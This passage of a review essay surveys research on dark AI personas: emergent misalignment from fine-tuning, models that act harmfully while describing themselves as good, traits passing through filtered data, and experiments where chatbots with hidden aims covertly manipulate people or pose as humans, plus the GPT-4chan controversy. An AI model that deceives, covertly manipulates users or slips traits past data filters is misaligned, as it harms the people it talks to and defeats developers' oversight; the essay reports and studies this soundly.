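Dexter, by contrast, was based on GPT-2, which had no assistant persona to change, so it only had to continue dark text in a dark voice. It also trained for up to about thirty passes through the corpus, while the models in the experiments by Vetter and colleagues trained for one. Longer training on human text might have had a larger effect on the chat models too. The eight questions about an assistant's views also don't measure how well a model writes a villain's lines.

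Screening fine-tuning data for villainous prose may not prevent dark personas. The most effective training text in these experiments was subtly harmful advice, from which its creators had removed anything overtly harmful.

### Removing the persona before it can form

Nadaf's experiments, published in July 2026, test more directly whether fine-tuning depends on something already in the model. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, another open chat model, the same reply twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Since the reply was identical, any difference in the model's activity had to come from how it represented the speaker.

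Nadaf repeated this for four subjects, including code and medicine, and reduced the differences for each to a few main directions, which together are called a subspace. On a scale where 1 means identical, the subspaces for different subjects overlapped by 0.51 on average, while random ones would overlap by less than 0.001. This shared persona subspace existed before any harmful fine-tuning.

The next step was to fine-tune the model on bad advice while removing the subspace from its activity:

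$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} - \mathbf{V}\mathbf{V}^{\top}\mathbf{h}$$

The columns of $\mathbf{V}$ are the persona directions, and $\mathbf{V}\mathbf{V}^{\top}\mathbf{h}$ is the part of the activity that lies along them. After ordinary fine-tuning, 27.7 per cent of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Removing the persona subspace throughout training reduced this to 0.0 per cent, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5 per cent. Adding the persona directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, also raised misalignment, with larger doses producing more of it, up to 45.4 per cent.

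The drop to zero is less impressive because the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give (its score for that fell from 0.90 to 0.00). Nadaf may have specifically prevented training on bad advice from causing general malice, or may just have made the model unable to learn any bad behavior. The injection experiment doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence that the subspace matters.

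Timing also mattered a lot. Removing the directions from an already misaligned model eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. Editing them out of the weights afterwards also failed, because about 97 per cent of the persona signal had re-formed in the space the edit was supposed to clear.

One of Nadaf's results fits the inference account badly. Models trained on insecure code gave 1.8 to 5.2 per cent misaligned answers on the eight standard questions, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 per cent for models trained on the same code labelled as educational. If the model were judging the speaker's intentions, the educational label should have reduced misalignment. This result is a reason for caution, but it doesn't overturn the original finding with GPT-4o, because the rates are low and come from one small model.

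Nadaf studied only the finished chat model, and so also can't say when the subspace formed. The work on OLMo suggests that a similar direction forms early in training. Neither study isolates the skilled manipulator, the kind of persona that most concerns fraud researchers. Such a person is usually careful, while "dangerously reckless" describes someone careless with others' safety.

### Is it a persona at all?

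Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that these models generalise from their training data in the ordinary way rather than acquiring a general evil persona, so harm is most likely on prompts that resemble that data. For each of 822 chatbot prompts, they measured how far the original model's internal activity was from its average on the fine-tuning prompts. The greater this distance, the less evil the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They grouped the prompts, which probably makes the relationship look stronger than it would for single prompts.

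They then compared fine-tuned models with models that had been told to be evil. Averaged over four models, the prompted persona showed almost no correlation with distance (−0.08), as one would expect of a character who is evil about everything. But the models varied a lot. In OLMo, one of the four, the correlation was −0.66 with the evil prompt and −0.65 after fine-tuning, so this test did not distinguish prompting from fine-tuning in that model.

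Li and colleagues make a stronger case against a single direction for misalignment. In OLMo, the direction from medical advice was similar to the one from financial advice (0.77) but unrelated to the one from insecure code (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice raised misalignment from 4.5 to 15.3 per cent. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code and code as advice without changing the content, misalignment fell by about half on average. Like Vetter and colleagues, they found that the form of the training text matters as well as its subject.

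These results rule out a simple switch from a helpful assistant to a single malicious persona that appears whatever the prompt. They are compatible with a weaker version of the persona account, in which fine-tuning makes a stored character more likely to appear, especially in response to prompts that resemble the training data. That version is harder to disprove, so its supporters need to specify in advance which prompts will elicit the character.

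Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to keep characters apart. They asked models to answer a moral questionnaire as each of 100 people, such as a tour guide specialising in Himalayan plants. GPT-4o chose the most extreme ratings 19 per cent of the time before training on insecure code and 73 per cent of the time afterwards. Its answers in the same role also varied more from one attempt to the next. Telling an ordinary model to play a toxic character lowered its ratings for care and fairness, but these ratings stayed high in the models trained on insecure code, so their answers didn't match those of the toxic characters the researchers tried.

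Training on secure code caused much of the same damage, raising GPT-4o's extreme ratings to 48 per cent. Fine-tuning on any kind of code may therefore account for much of the loss. Costa and Vicente accept that a shift towards a dark character and a general collapse could happen together. Collapse would be the worse problem for a novelist or game designer, because a model that can no longer keep characters distinct can't write a convincing villain or victim.

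A persona should also have a consistent view of itself. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned one model, Qwen 2.5 32B, on six harmful datasets and asked each version whether it resembled a well-behaved or a misaligned AI system. The harm rates count a question if the worst of ten answers was harmful:

| Training data | Chose the misaligned description | Questions with a harmful answer |
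|---|---|---|
| Financial, medical or extreme-sports advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Legal advice | 0% | 92% |
| Security advice | 0% | 97% |

The version trained on insecure code also tended not to identify its harmful replies as its own. When it had to choose between its own reply and an alternative, it picked the right one only 14 per cent of the time. Some of these models behave harmfully and describe themselves as harmful, while others behave harmfully but describe themselves as good, so they have no single, consistent villain's personality.

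A model that behaves harmfully but describes itself as harmless could easily pass a questionnaire such as the SD3. There is no evidence that such models are hiding anything, as a con man does when he denies enjoying manipulation. In a preliminary analysis, the researchers found that harmful behaviour and self-description lie along nearly unrelated directions in the models' activity, so training may change one and leave the other largely unchanged.

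### What later training removes

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) changed the text that models learn from before any fine-tuning. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and added synthetic documents about AI systems that behaved either well or badly. These documents made up about 1 per cent of the training text. They then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, such as making a successor model secretly loyal to itself. All the models went through the same post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant.

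| Added documents | Misaligned choices before post-training | Misaligned choices after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 34% |
| Badly behaved AIs, throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Badly behaved AIs, only in the last tenth or so | 67% | 42% |
| Well-behaved AIs, throughout | 9% | 9% |

(The last column is for models told to be helpful, honest and harmless.)

The good examples had a large and lasting effect, but the bad ones had a lasting effect only when they came late in training. A model trained on bad examples throughout ended up better behaved than one trained on none. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

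They also gave the models TRAIT, the scenario test of the Dark Triad that Popa and colleagues used. Before post-training, the added documents changed dark-trait scores somewhat, though not always in the expected direction. Post-training removed most of these differences, but the differences in the scenarios about AI conduct remained. A model's apparent personality may therefore be easier to change than its choices, which is another reason not to rely on personality scores.

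None of these documents was about human villains, so the study is only indirect evidence about film scripts. In a more relevant side experiment, adding fiction with virtuous AI characters worked much less well than adding plain documents about how AIs behave. The team thinks this is because too much of a story is plot and scenery, or because small models can't apply a story's lesson to a serious decision. Fiction about villains may influence an assistant only weakly for the same reasons, which would fit the failure of the web documents.

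### Traits that pass through filtered text

The training text discussed so far was about harm, villains or the conduct of AI, but in 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a trait can also pass from one model to another through unrelated text, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers prompt a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and have it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tune a "student" model on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes enthusiastically names the cat. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in several OpenAI models and one from the Qwen family, and for misalignment as well as for favourite animals.

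Their explanation depends on the student and teacher starting with the same weights. The teacher's trait is a small change to those weights, which slightly alters the probabilities of everything it writes, including numbers. When a student with the same starting weights learns to reproduce those numbers, the easiest adjustment includes part of the same change, so the student also acquires the trait. A student with different starting weights would need a different adjustment to produce the same numbers, so it should learn them without the trait.

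The follow-up studies mostly agree that similarity matters, but disagree about whether it is essential. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. For example, an OLMo student chose cats 1.7 per cent of the time after learning from a cat-loving Qwen teacher, compared with 1.5 per cent before. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found weak transfer between different models after a much larger search, with small models and many training settings. They counted the runs in which the student favoured the teacher's animal more than any comparison student did:

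| Teacher and student | Runs with this result | Typical rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes of the same model family | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Shared starting weights thus help transfer a great deal, but they are not strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo also obtained transfer when they trained all of a student's weights. This is evidence against the effect being an artefact of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains only a small set of added weights.

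Filtering can fail because the signal may not be in any word a filter would look for. In one test, Tang, Anand and Paulo replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that occurred with the same frequencies. These still passed on 40 to 92 per cent of the preference in the Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo. A filter for the word "cat" would have removed nothing, and Dexter's ban on "psychopath" and related words, or a filter for hostile language, would also fail against a trait carried this way.

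It is less certain that a callous or manipulative persona would transfer as readily as a love of cats, because most follow-ups have tested harmless preferences. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* found that traits transferred only if steering could induce them. Steering can induce evil, so evil could plausibly transfer too. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student also tends to pick up traits similar to its teacher's. If this extends to dark traits, a callous teacher might also pass on some related ones.

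The risk of hidden transfer depends on whether the model being trained shares a design and starting weights with the model that produced the training text. Neuman and colleagues trained BERT on sentences from GPT-2, which differs in both, so hidden transfer was probably slight. The risk is much greater for a developer who has a model play villains, filters its replies and then trains another copy of the same model on them. The role-play method that adds a villain model's approved replies back into its training data is close to this, and its safety filter scores only the replies' apparent content.

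## Effects on people: experiments and observed misuse

To find out whether text from a dark persona harms anyone, researchers have to show it to people and measure what changes.

The worry about dark personas combines three claims: that models can produce callous or manipulative text, that such text changes what people believe and do, and that a model fine-tuned into a dark persona changes people more than an ordinary model with a prompt. The work on Dexter, villain dialogue and steering already supports the first claim. Experiments since 2025 give fairly good evidence that prompted models can change beliefs and choices, at least for a while. They offer almost no evidence that a dark persona does this better, and in most of them the model that succeeded was pleasant.

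### Advice from an agent with a hidden aim

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people everyday decisions to make with advice from GPT-4o. Some chose products, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medication. Others chose how to handle an emotional problem, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful options included a product that might not exist and a habit of blaming oneself. Participants rated the options, talked to GPT-4o for at least ten turns and rated them again.

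The researchers used three versions of the agent. A neutral one tried to help. A manipulative one had a hidden aim of steering the person towards a particular harmful option. The third had the same aim and a list of manipulation techniques from the psychological literature.

| Change after the conversation | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
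| Purchases: moved to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: moved to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

(For harmful purchases, the paper's abstract gives 35.8 per cent with the neutral agent and 62.3 per cent with the hidden aim. That still leaves a gap of about 26 points.)

Giving the agent the list of techniques did not change how many people moved to a harmful option. In the purchase decisions, the list may have made the agent easier to spot, since 28.9 per cent of participants who met the agent with the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2 per cent of those who met the agent without it. Most people still described both manipulative agents as helpful.

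The agent with the list also used its gentler techniques more often than the harsher ones. In the emotional problems, it tried to make the person feel good in 45.8 per cent of its replies and to induce guilt in 5.1 per cent.

The experiment probably overstates the effect of manipulation because it had no group that decided without an agent. The neutral agent gave good advice and moved many people to the best option, so part of the gap between the groups comes from help the others did not get. The decisions were also hypothetical, and someone choosing a tracker for an imaginary customer may follow advice more readily than someone spending their own money.

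### More manipulation without much more effect

A much larger study from Google DeepMind attached some apparent stakes. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, recruited 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India and had them consider a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of moving them in one direction. A control group read cards with one-sided arguments instead. Afterwards, participants could act on their views, for example by giving up part of a bonus payment to support a campaign group. (The group was fictitious, but they didn't know that.)

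The researchers prompted Gemini to use specific manipulative techniques with roughly half of the people who talked to it. With the rest, they gave it the same covert goal but instructed it not to deceive anyone or invent information. They scored the conversations about public policy for eight kinds of manipulation, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. At least one kind appeared in 30.3 per cent of replies when Gemini was instructed to manipulate and in 8.8 per cent when it was not.

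The version of Gemini with manipulative instructions used more than three times as much manipulation as the version without them, but the two usually had similar effects. Talking to either version generally changed people's views about policy and investment more than reading the cards did. The manipulative version was better, however, at strengthening people's existing preferences about investments and at reversing their preferences about supplements. In the supplement study, Gemini generally had less influence, and the version without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening a preference.

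Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change people's beliefs, while those that maligned other people or made participants doubt their surroundings were more likely to. These correlations do not establish that guilt backfires, because a model may turn to guilt when someone is already resisting, and the researchers did not correct for the number of correlations they tested. But the overall result agrees with Sabour and colleagues' finding that visible manipulation is a poor measure of influence. A detector that counts appeals to guilt would therefore often miss the conversations that changed people's minds.

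The effects also varied by country, with India differing from the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. Much of the other research on AI persuasion used American or British participants, so its figures may not apply elsewhere.

### Moral judgements and conspiracy theories

Some of the effects chatbots have on people last after the conversation ends. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative. Each person then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that secretly argued against their rating and four with one that avoided moral questions. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the person had rated an act above the midpoint of the nine-point scale, and for strictness if they had rated it below.

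The average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 when the chatbot argued for leniency and was 6.8 two weeks later. Among the 26 people for whom it also argued for strictness, the average in those cases rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings of the other acts barely changed. Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that people did not notice the attempt to influence them, which is plausible, but participants could also have noticed it and still liked the chatbot.

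Extreme answers tend to drift towards the middle when people answer a question again. The chatbot pushed answers in the same direction, so this drift could have contributed to the change. The control condition is an imperfect check because its ratings started near the middle on average. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out, but the sample is small and a larger replication would help. The change in moral judgement had no consistent effect on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoer.

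*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. A model then argued for or against the theory. Ordinary GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 points when arguing against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false, so the model was about as persuasive when arguing for a false claim as for a true one.

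One participant was 49 per cent confident that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. After GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, the participant's confidence rose to 99 per cent. A second conversation, which corrected the false claims, lowered it to 10 per cent. On average, the correction left people believing the theory slightly less than they had at the start. This is encouraging, but the correction came immediately, and a real manipulator wouldn't provide one.

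Instructing the model to use only accurate information reduced the increase in belief in conspiracy theories to 4.6 points and left its arguments against them nearly as effective. In about 15 per cent of conversations, the model stopped promoting the theory and often argued against it instead. When it did promote the theory, it could still mislead people by selecting true facts and omitting their context.

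The last experiment used newer models with their normal safeguards:

| Model told to promote the theory | Average change in belief |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 lowered belief because it mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theory. Developers have since replaced these models, so the ranking is out of date, but the range of results shows how much a model's effect on belief depends on its developer's choices.

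Participants' beliefs changed more than their willingness to act on them. Before and after the conversation, participants wrote a social media post and said how likely they were to share it. Conversations promoting a conspiracy increased the proportion willing to post in its favour by at most about nine percentage points, depending on the model, and none of these increases was statistically significant. Conversations debunking it reduced that proportion by 24 points. People may be more cautious about endorsing a claim in public than about partly believing it in private.

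### The Reddit experiment

The people in those experiments had agreed to take part in research, but users of *Change My View*, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, were studied without their knowledge. Users there post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted replies from accounts run largely by language models. The extended abstract *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) reports the results.

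The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. Generic replies used only the post. Personalised replies also used the author's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, as predicted by another model from their posting history. The third kind came from a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas, so that it would write in the forum's style.

For every post, the software generated 16 candidate replies and a model acting as judge compared them in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winner for harmful content before it appeared. These are the shares that earned a delta:

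| Reply | Earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| Generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| Fine-tuned on the forum | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human users' direct replies | 3% | 2–3% |

The human figure is easy to beat because it covers every direct reply, including careless ones, whereas each of the models' replies had ranked above 15 others. Still, the generic replies did better than 98 per cent of individual users who commented regularly, so weak competition is unlikely to be the only reason for the models' advantage.

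The missing posts are a bigger concern, because the analysis covers only 478 of the 1,061 posts the accounts commented on. The researchers left out posts that were later deleted, and if people were more likely to delete a post after an unconvincing exchange, the published rates would be too high. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 137 deltas from 1,783 comments, or 7.7 per cent. The two sets of figures measure different things, but the lower one gives a better idea of how often a single comment succeeded.

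According to the forum's moderators, some of the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Such identities are manipulative even when the argument is sound, because readers give weight to experience that nobody had. The abstract has no separate results for these replies, so it doesn't show how much the false identities helped. A delta doesn't show that the reader was harmed either, since they might have changed their mind for a good reason.

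The university's ethics committee had approved the study, and the researchers planned to tell the forum afterwards. When they did, the moderators told members, "We think this was wrong", and rejected the excuse that nobody had done such an experiment before (quoted in Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*). Users had not consented to the experiment, or to having a model infer their ethnicity and politics. The moderators filed a complaint and asked the university to prevent publication because they thought publishing the study would encourage other researchers to run similar experiments. The researchers then decided not to publish, so there is no full paper to check the abstract against.

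### A week of friendly messages

Fraud usually depends on a relationship that lasts longer than one exchange. *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, whose tests of safety filters appear above, also compared a model with human operators over seven days. The researchers told 22 volunteers that they would be chatting with two people on WhatsApp, but one was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o. Both partners had similar invented life stories and followed a plan based on real scammers' playbooks, though the conversations stayed platonic.

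On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Of the 22 volunteers, 46 per cent (about ten) did so for the model and 18 per cent (about four) for the human. Volunteers also reported more emotional trust in the model than in the human and sent it most of their messages. One called it "a very good listener", and another said that talking to it was "almost addictive".

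The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, while real scammers have months of practice, so the study did not test the model against professionals. The human and model partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, and some volunteers may have preferred the productivity tool. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out. Installing a free app is also a much smaller commitment than handing over one's savings. The study is stronger evidence that a model posing as a person can hold someone's trust for a week than that it is two and a half times as persuasive as a human.

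The model gained that trust by asking about people's lives, remembering the answers and sounding interested. These ordinary habits of a friendly assistant seem to have worked without a villainous tone.

### What scam workers report

Criminals already use models this way. Between 2022 and 2025, the same team interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations, mainly in Southeast Asia. Of these, 115 were low-level workers, most of them survivors of human trafficking, and 30 had more senior or specialised roles. The team also spoke to five victims.

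From late 2024, the interviewers asked about AI in detail. All 34 insiders they spoke to in this period said ChatGPT was part of their daily work. Workers used it to polish and translate their messages and to draft replies. An AI specialist at one syndicate said it saved time and made the scripts more convincing.

The personas were warm and respectable; open contempt would have ended conversations with targets early. One survivor had played a successful woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry, made small investments and "longed for love". The job made her seem financially independent, and most men would not ask much about it. Another worker described being trained to give targets "emotional value".

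People still did most of the work. In one operation of about 300 staff, 87 per cent made first contact or built trust, the tasks a model could most easily take over. The team found no case of a model running the trust-building stage by itself, and insiders said trafficked workers were still cheaper than a model. Senior staff handled the final stage, when victims hand over large sums, because managers considered it too important to delegate.

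These interviews show that fraudsters use ordinary commercial models to maintain invented personas. They can't show how much more money victims lost as a result, because nobody knows how the same operations would have done without a model. The team found its interviewees largely through charities and survivor networks, so their experiences may not be typical of the trade. None of the uses they described required a model fine-tuned to be callous.

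### Companion apps and the effect of warmth

Some manipulation comes from products that people choose to use. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined how companion apps reply when a user tries to leave. A language model played the user, chatted briefly with a companion and said goodbye. The researchers collected 200 replies from each of six apps and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. Some replies implied that leaving would hurt the companion, while others pressed the user with questions or ignored the goodbye.

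On three of the apps, including Character.ai, the researchers tested popular characters. Because a model played the user, the audit is evidence of what these products write, but not of whether a person would have stayed. The tactics also rely more on neediness than cruelty, so the audit provides little evidence about characters who openly abuse the user.

To measure how a model's warmth affects people, researchers have to vary it while keeping the rest of the model the same. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* by steering Llama 3.1 70B to five levels, from cold and formal to intensely friendly. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version every weekday for four weeks, and another 1,506 had a single conversation.

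The warm versions increased attachment. On a scale of 0 to 100, people who used them reported about six points more sadness at the end of conversations than people who used the cold versions, and felt about ten points better understood. They also relied on the model a little more and were slightly more comfortable telling it personal things, which would help a fraudster.

However, people enjoyed the warm versions less as the weeks passed. Kirk and colleagues looked for participants who wanted the model more while liking it less, a pattern associated with dependence. They estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more showed this pattern. Four weeks with a warm version had no measurable effect on emotional or social health.

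The moderately warm version appealed to people most and produced the most attachment. The most intensely friendly version did worse on both measures, perhaps because people found so much emotion from a machine off-putting. A persona designed to be as affectionate as possible might therefore be less effective than a more restrained one.

None of these versions had a hidden aim, so the trial measured the effect of tone, not manipulation. But it helps explain why the romance agent did well. Warmth produces attachment, which makes people more willing to grant a later request.

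Few experiments on people have tested openly callous personas. The coldest version in the trial by Kirk and colleagues was formal, not cruel. Even so, 15.8 per cent of those who chose to say goodbye to it felt worse afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5 per cent for the other versions. GPT-4chan, a model fine-tuned on abusive forum posts, wrote to real forum users in 2022, but no controlled study measured its effect on them.

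Cruel text could hurt a reader without persuading them of anything. An insult from a trusted AI companion might cause distress that studies of opinion change would miss. The evidence of influence comes mostly from warm or reasonable-sounding models, and the harm that a callous one might do remains largely unmeasured. Hostility towards people other than the reader may be a partial exception, since maligning others was associated with greater changes in belief in the conversations that Akbulut and colleagues studied.

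### Whether fine-tuning makes a model more persuasive

Three experiments allow a rough comparison between a fine-tuned model and an ordinary one with a prompt. The first is the Reddit study. The second, by Costello and colleagues, used a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned to remove nearly all its safeguards. The third, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), measured how far the political opinions of 835 Americans moved after they read short texts.

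| Outcome | Fine-tuned model | Ordinary model with a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in conspiracy belief (0 to 100) | 13.6 points | 11.9 points |
| Reddit replies that earned a delta | 9% | 17% |
| Average change in political opinion | 0.18 | 0.05 |

The difference in conspiracy belief was not statistically significant, and the two groups took part in separate experiments. Removing the safeguards seems to have added little because ordinary GPT-4o already tried to promote conspiracies in 97 per cent of conversations, the same rate as the version without safeguards.

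The fine-tuned model did worse on Reddit, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The fine-tuned replies came from GPT-4o alone, while the generic and personalised replies came from a mixture of three models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the judge had a more varied set of candidates to choose from in those two conditions. Training on the forum's comments may also have made the model imitate their style, including the weaknesses of human writing, without learning what had made them convincing.

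Dalmiere and colleagues, by contrast, found that training a model on persuasive arguments made it more persuasive. They started with a small Llama model whose tendency to refuse had already been reduced, and trained it first on web pages about conspiracy theories and then on persuasive arguments. Participants read personalised texts on ten issues, such as whether to keep the penny in circulation. The model's texts moved opinions by 0.10 on average after the conspiracy training alone, and by 0.18 after the training on arguments. A final stage of preference training made no significant difference.

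GPT-4's texts moved opinions no more than neutral ones did, which is surprising because similar models were persuasive in other studies. One reason may be that people read a single text on each issue instead of having a conversation. The comparison with GPT-4 also mixes the effect of training with differences between the two models. The change within the Llama model is more informative, but it is modest (effect size 0.30). Dalmiere and colleagues did not preregister the study, so readers can't check its analysis against a plan made public in advance.

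Training on ordinary arguments helped. Conspiracy pages, the closest thing in the study to dark material, produced a less persuasive model. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI (2025)* took a similar approach on a larger scale, training models on 9,270 highly persuasive conversations. Akbulut and colleagues report that it found the amount of factual information in the replies mattered more than personalisation or model size. If so, a manipulative model may benefit most from learning how to argue, which a film villain's dialogue is unlikely to teach.

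An experiment without human participants supports the same conclusion. In *Emergent Persuasion* (2025), steering a small Qwen model towards an "evil" persona did little to increase its attempts at persuasion, while fine-tuning it on harmless examples of persuasion reliably increased them. The researchers counted attempts, so the result doesn't show how many would have succeeded.

No participant in these experiments talked to a model fine-tuned on villains' lines or dark personality questionnaires. Whether such a model would manipulate people better than a prompted one is therefore untested, and the indirect evidence gives little reason to expect that it would.

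Fine-tuning may be more useful to an abuser for making a model comply. GPT-5.2 tried to promote the conspiracy in only about a fifth of conversations. Dalmiere and colleagues needed the conspiracy training because their Llama model still refused requests to make a text more persuasive. Someone who can change the weights has an advantage over someone who can only write prompts when a model refuses. A prompt was enough for the models that complied, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4 in the conspiracy experiment.

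## Who should be able to build and release such models

Anyone with an open model, some text and a rented computer can fine-tune the model to write in a callous persona without asking permission. Whether this is acceptable depends partly on which step they take, since training the model, publishing the method, letting people talk to the model and releasing the weights carry different risks. Many people who object to one of these accept another.

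### Dexter: a recipe with no discussion of misuse

Neuman and colleagues published nearly everything needed to rebuild Dexter. Their paper names the films and forums, prints all 40 seed sentences and the 28-word list, and gives the settings for training and sampling. It doesn't discuss misuse, and it ends by suggesting that the pipeline could be adapted to other subjects where labelled text is scarce, such as suicide and school shooters.

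Both suggestions have a good purpose. Synthetic suicidal messages could be used to train a classifier that helps a crisis line decide whom to answer first, and Neuman had already worked on ranking texts so that investigators could find potential school shooters. But the method requires building a generator before the classifier. A model that writes hopeless first-person statements on demand could be used to encourage someone on a forum to act on suicidal thoughts, and one that writes like a school shooter could produce fake threats that the police would have to take seriously. The paper could easily have included a paragraph on who should have access to such generators.

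In Dexter's case, publication probably did little harm, since the model was old and the seeds were too blunt to use on a victim. Publishing the word list, rather than withholding it as a precaution, also made it much easier for outsiders to spot the likely bias towards open cruelty.

### GPT-4chan

Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher and popular YouTuber, went much further in June 2022. He fine-tuned GPT-J, an openly available language model, on 134.5 million posts from /pol/, the "politically incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan. Racism, antisemitism and misogyny are routine there. The posts came from a public research dataset covering about three and a half years. Kilcher called the resulting model, GPT-4chan, "good, in a terrible sense".

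Kilcher then let the model post on /pol/ without telling the users. Mellor (2022), in *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’*, reports that ten bots made 30,000 posts over two 24-hour periods, about a tenth of all posts on the board. Users noticed the volume and argued over whether they were dealing with a government agent, a team of people or a bot. Blank posts eventually gave the bots away. The bots had learned to imitate users who post a picture with no text, but they couldn't upload pictures. After Kilcher removed them, users went on accusing one another of being bots.

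On 3 June Kilcher published a video about the experiment. According to The Gradient (2022), he also released the trained weights, the code for running the model on a server and a website where anyone could try it. He withheld the bots' code and offered the logs of their conversations only to researchers who contacted him. The documentation warned that the model would produce hate speech and advised against deploying it without strict limits.

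GPT-4chan's weights were on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. The company first decided to leave them up, provided that the documentation carried clear warnings and visitors couldn't run the model on the page. Clément Delangue, its chief executive, disapproved of the bots but thought researchers could learn from the model. After several days of criticism, the company rushed to release a "gating" feature, which makes users request access or agree to conditions, and applied it to the model. Soon afterwards it blocked all downloads.

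By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times. A user on the model's discussion page could no longer get the files, and someone who had already copied them to GitHub and the Internet Archive replied with links.

### What the critics objected to

KCramer opened that discussion, in *Decision to Post*, by accepting that someone might reasonably train a model on 4chan and test it, but objected to Kilcher letting it make 30,000 unfiltered posts. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher, agreed, calling the posting an experiment on people, many of them probably teenagers, who had not consented to it. Oakden-Rayner also objected to the free download of the model and proposed a system that medical researchers already use for sensitive data, in which applicants describe their project and sign an agreement. One well-known database also requires applicants to pass a course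 in research ethics first.

On 21 June, Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University published a statement condemning the deployment, and 360 people had signed it by 5 July. Liang, too, said there were legitimate reasons to train a model on toxic text, but argued that none of them applied to this deployment.

Dustin Tran, a researcher at Google Brain, opposed both the unrestricted deployment and the statement condemning it. Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* quotes Tran as saying that a condemnation letter against one independent researcher "smells of unnecessary pitchfork behaviour", and that more civil and practical responses must exist. This is a fair objection to the method. An open letter has no procedure for hearing the accused and does nothing about the next model, and hundreds of senior signatories are a lot for one person to face.

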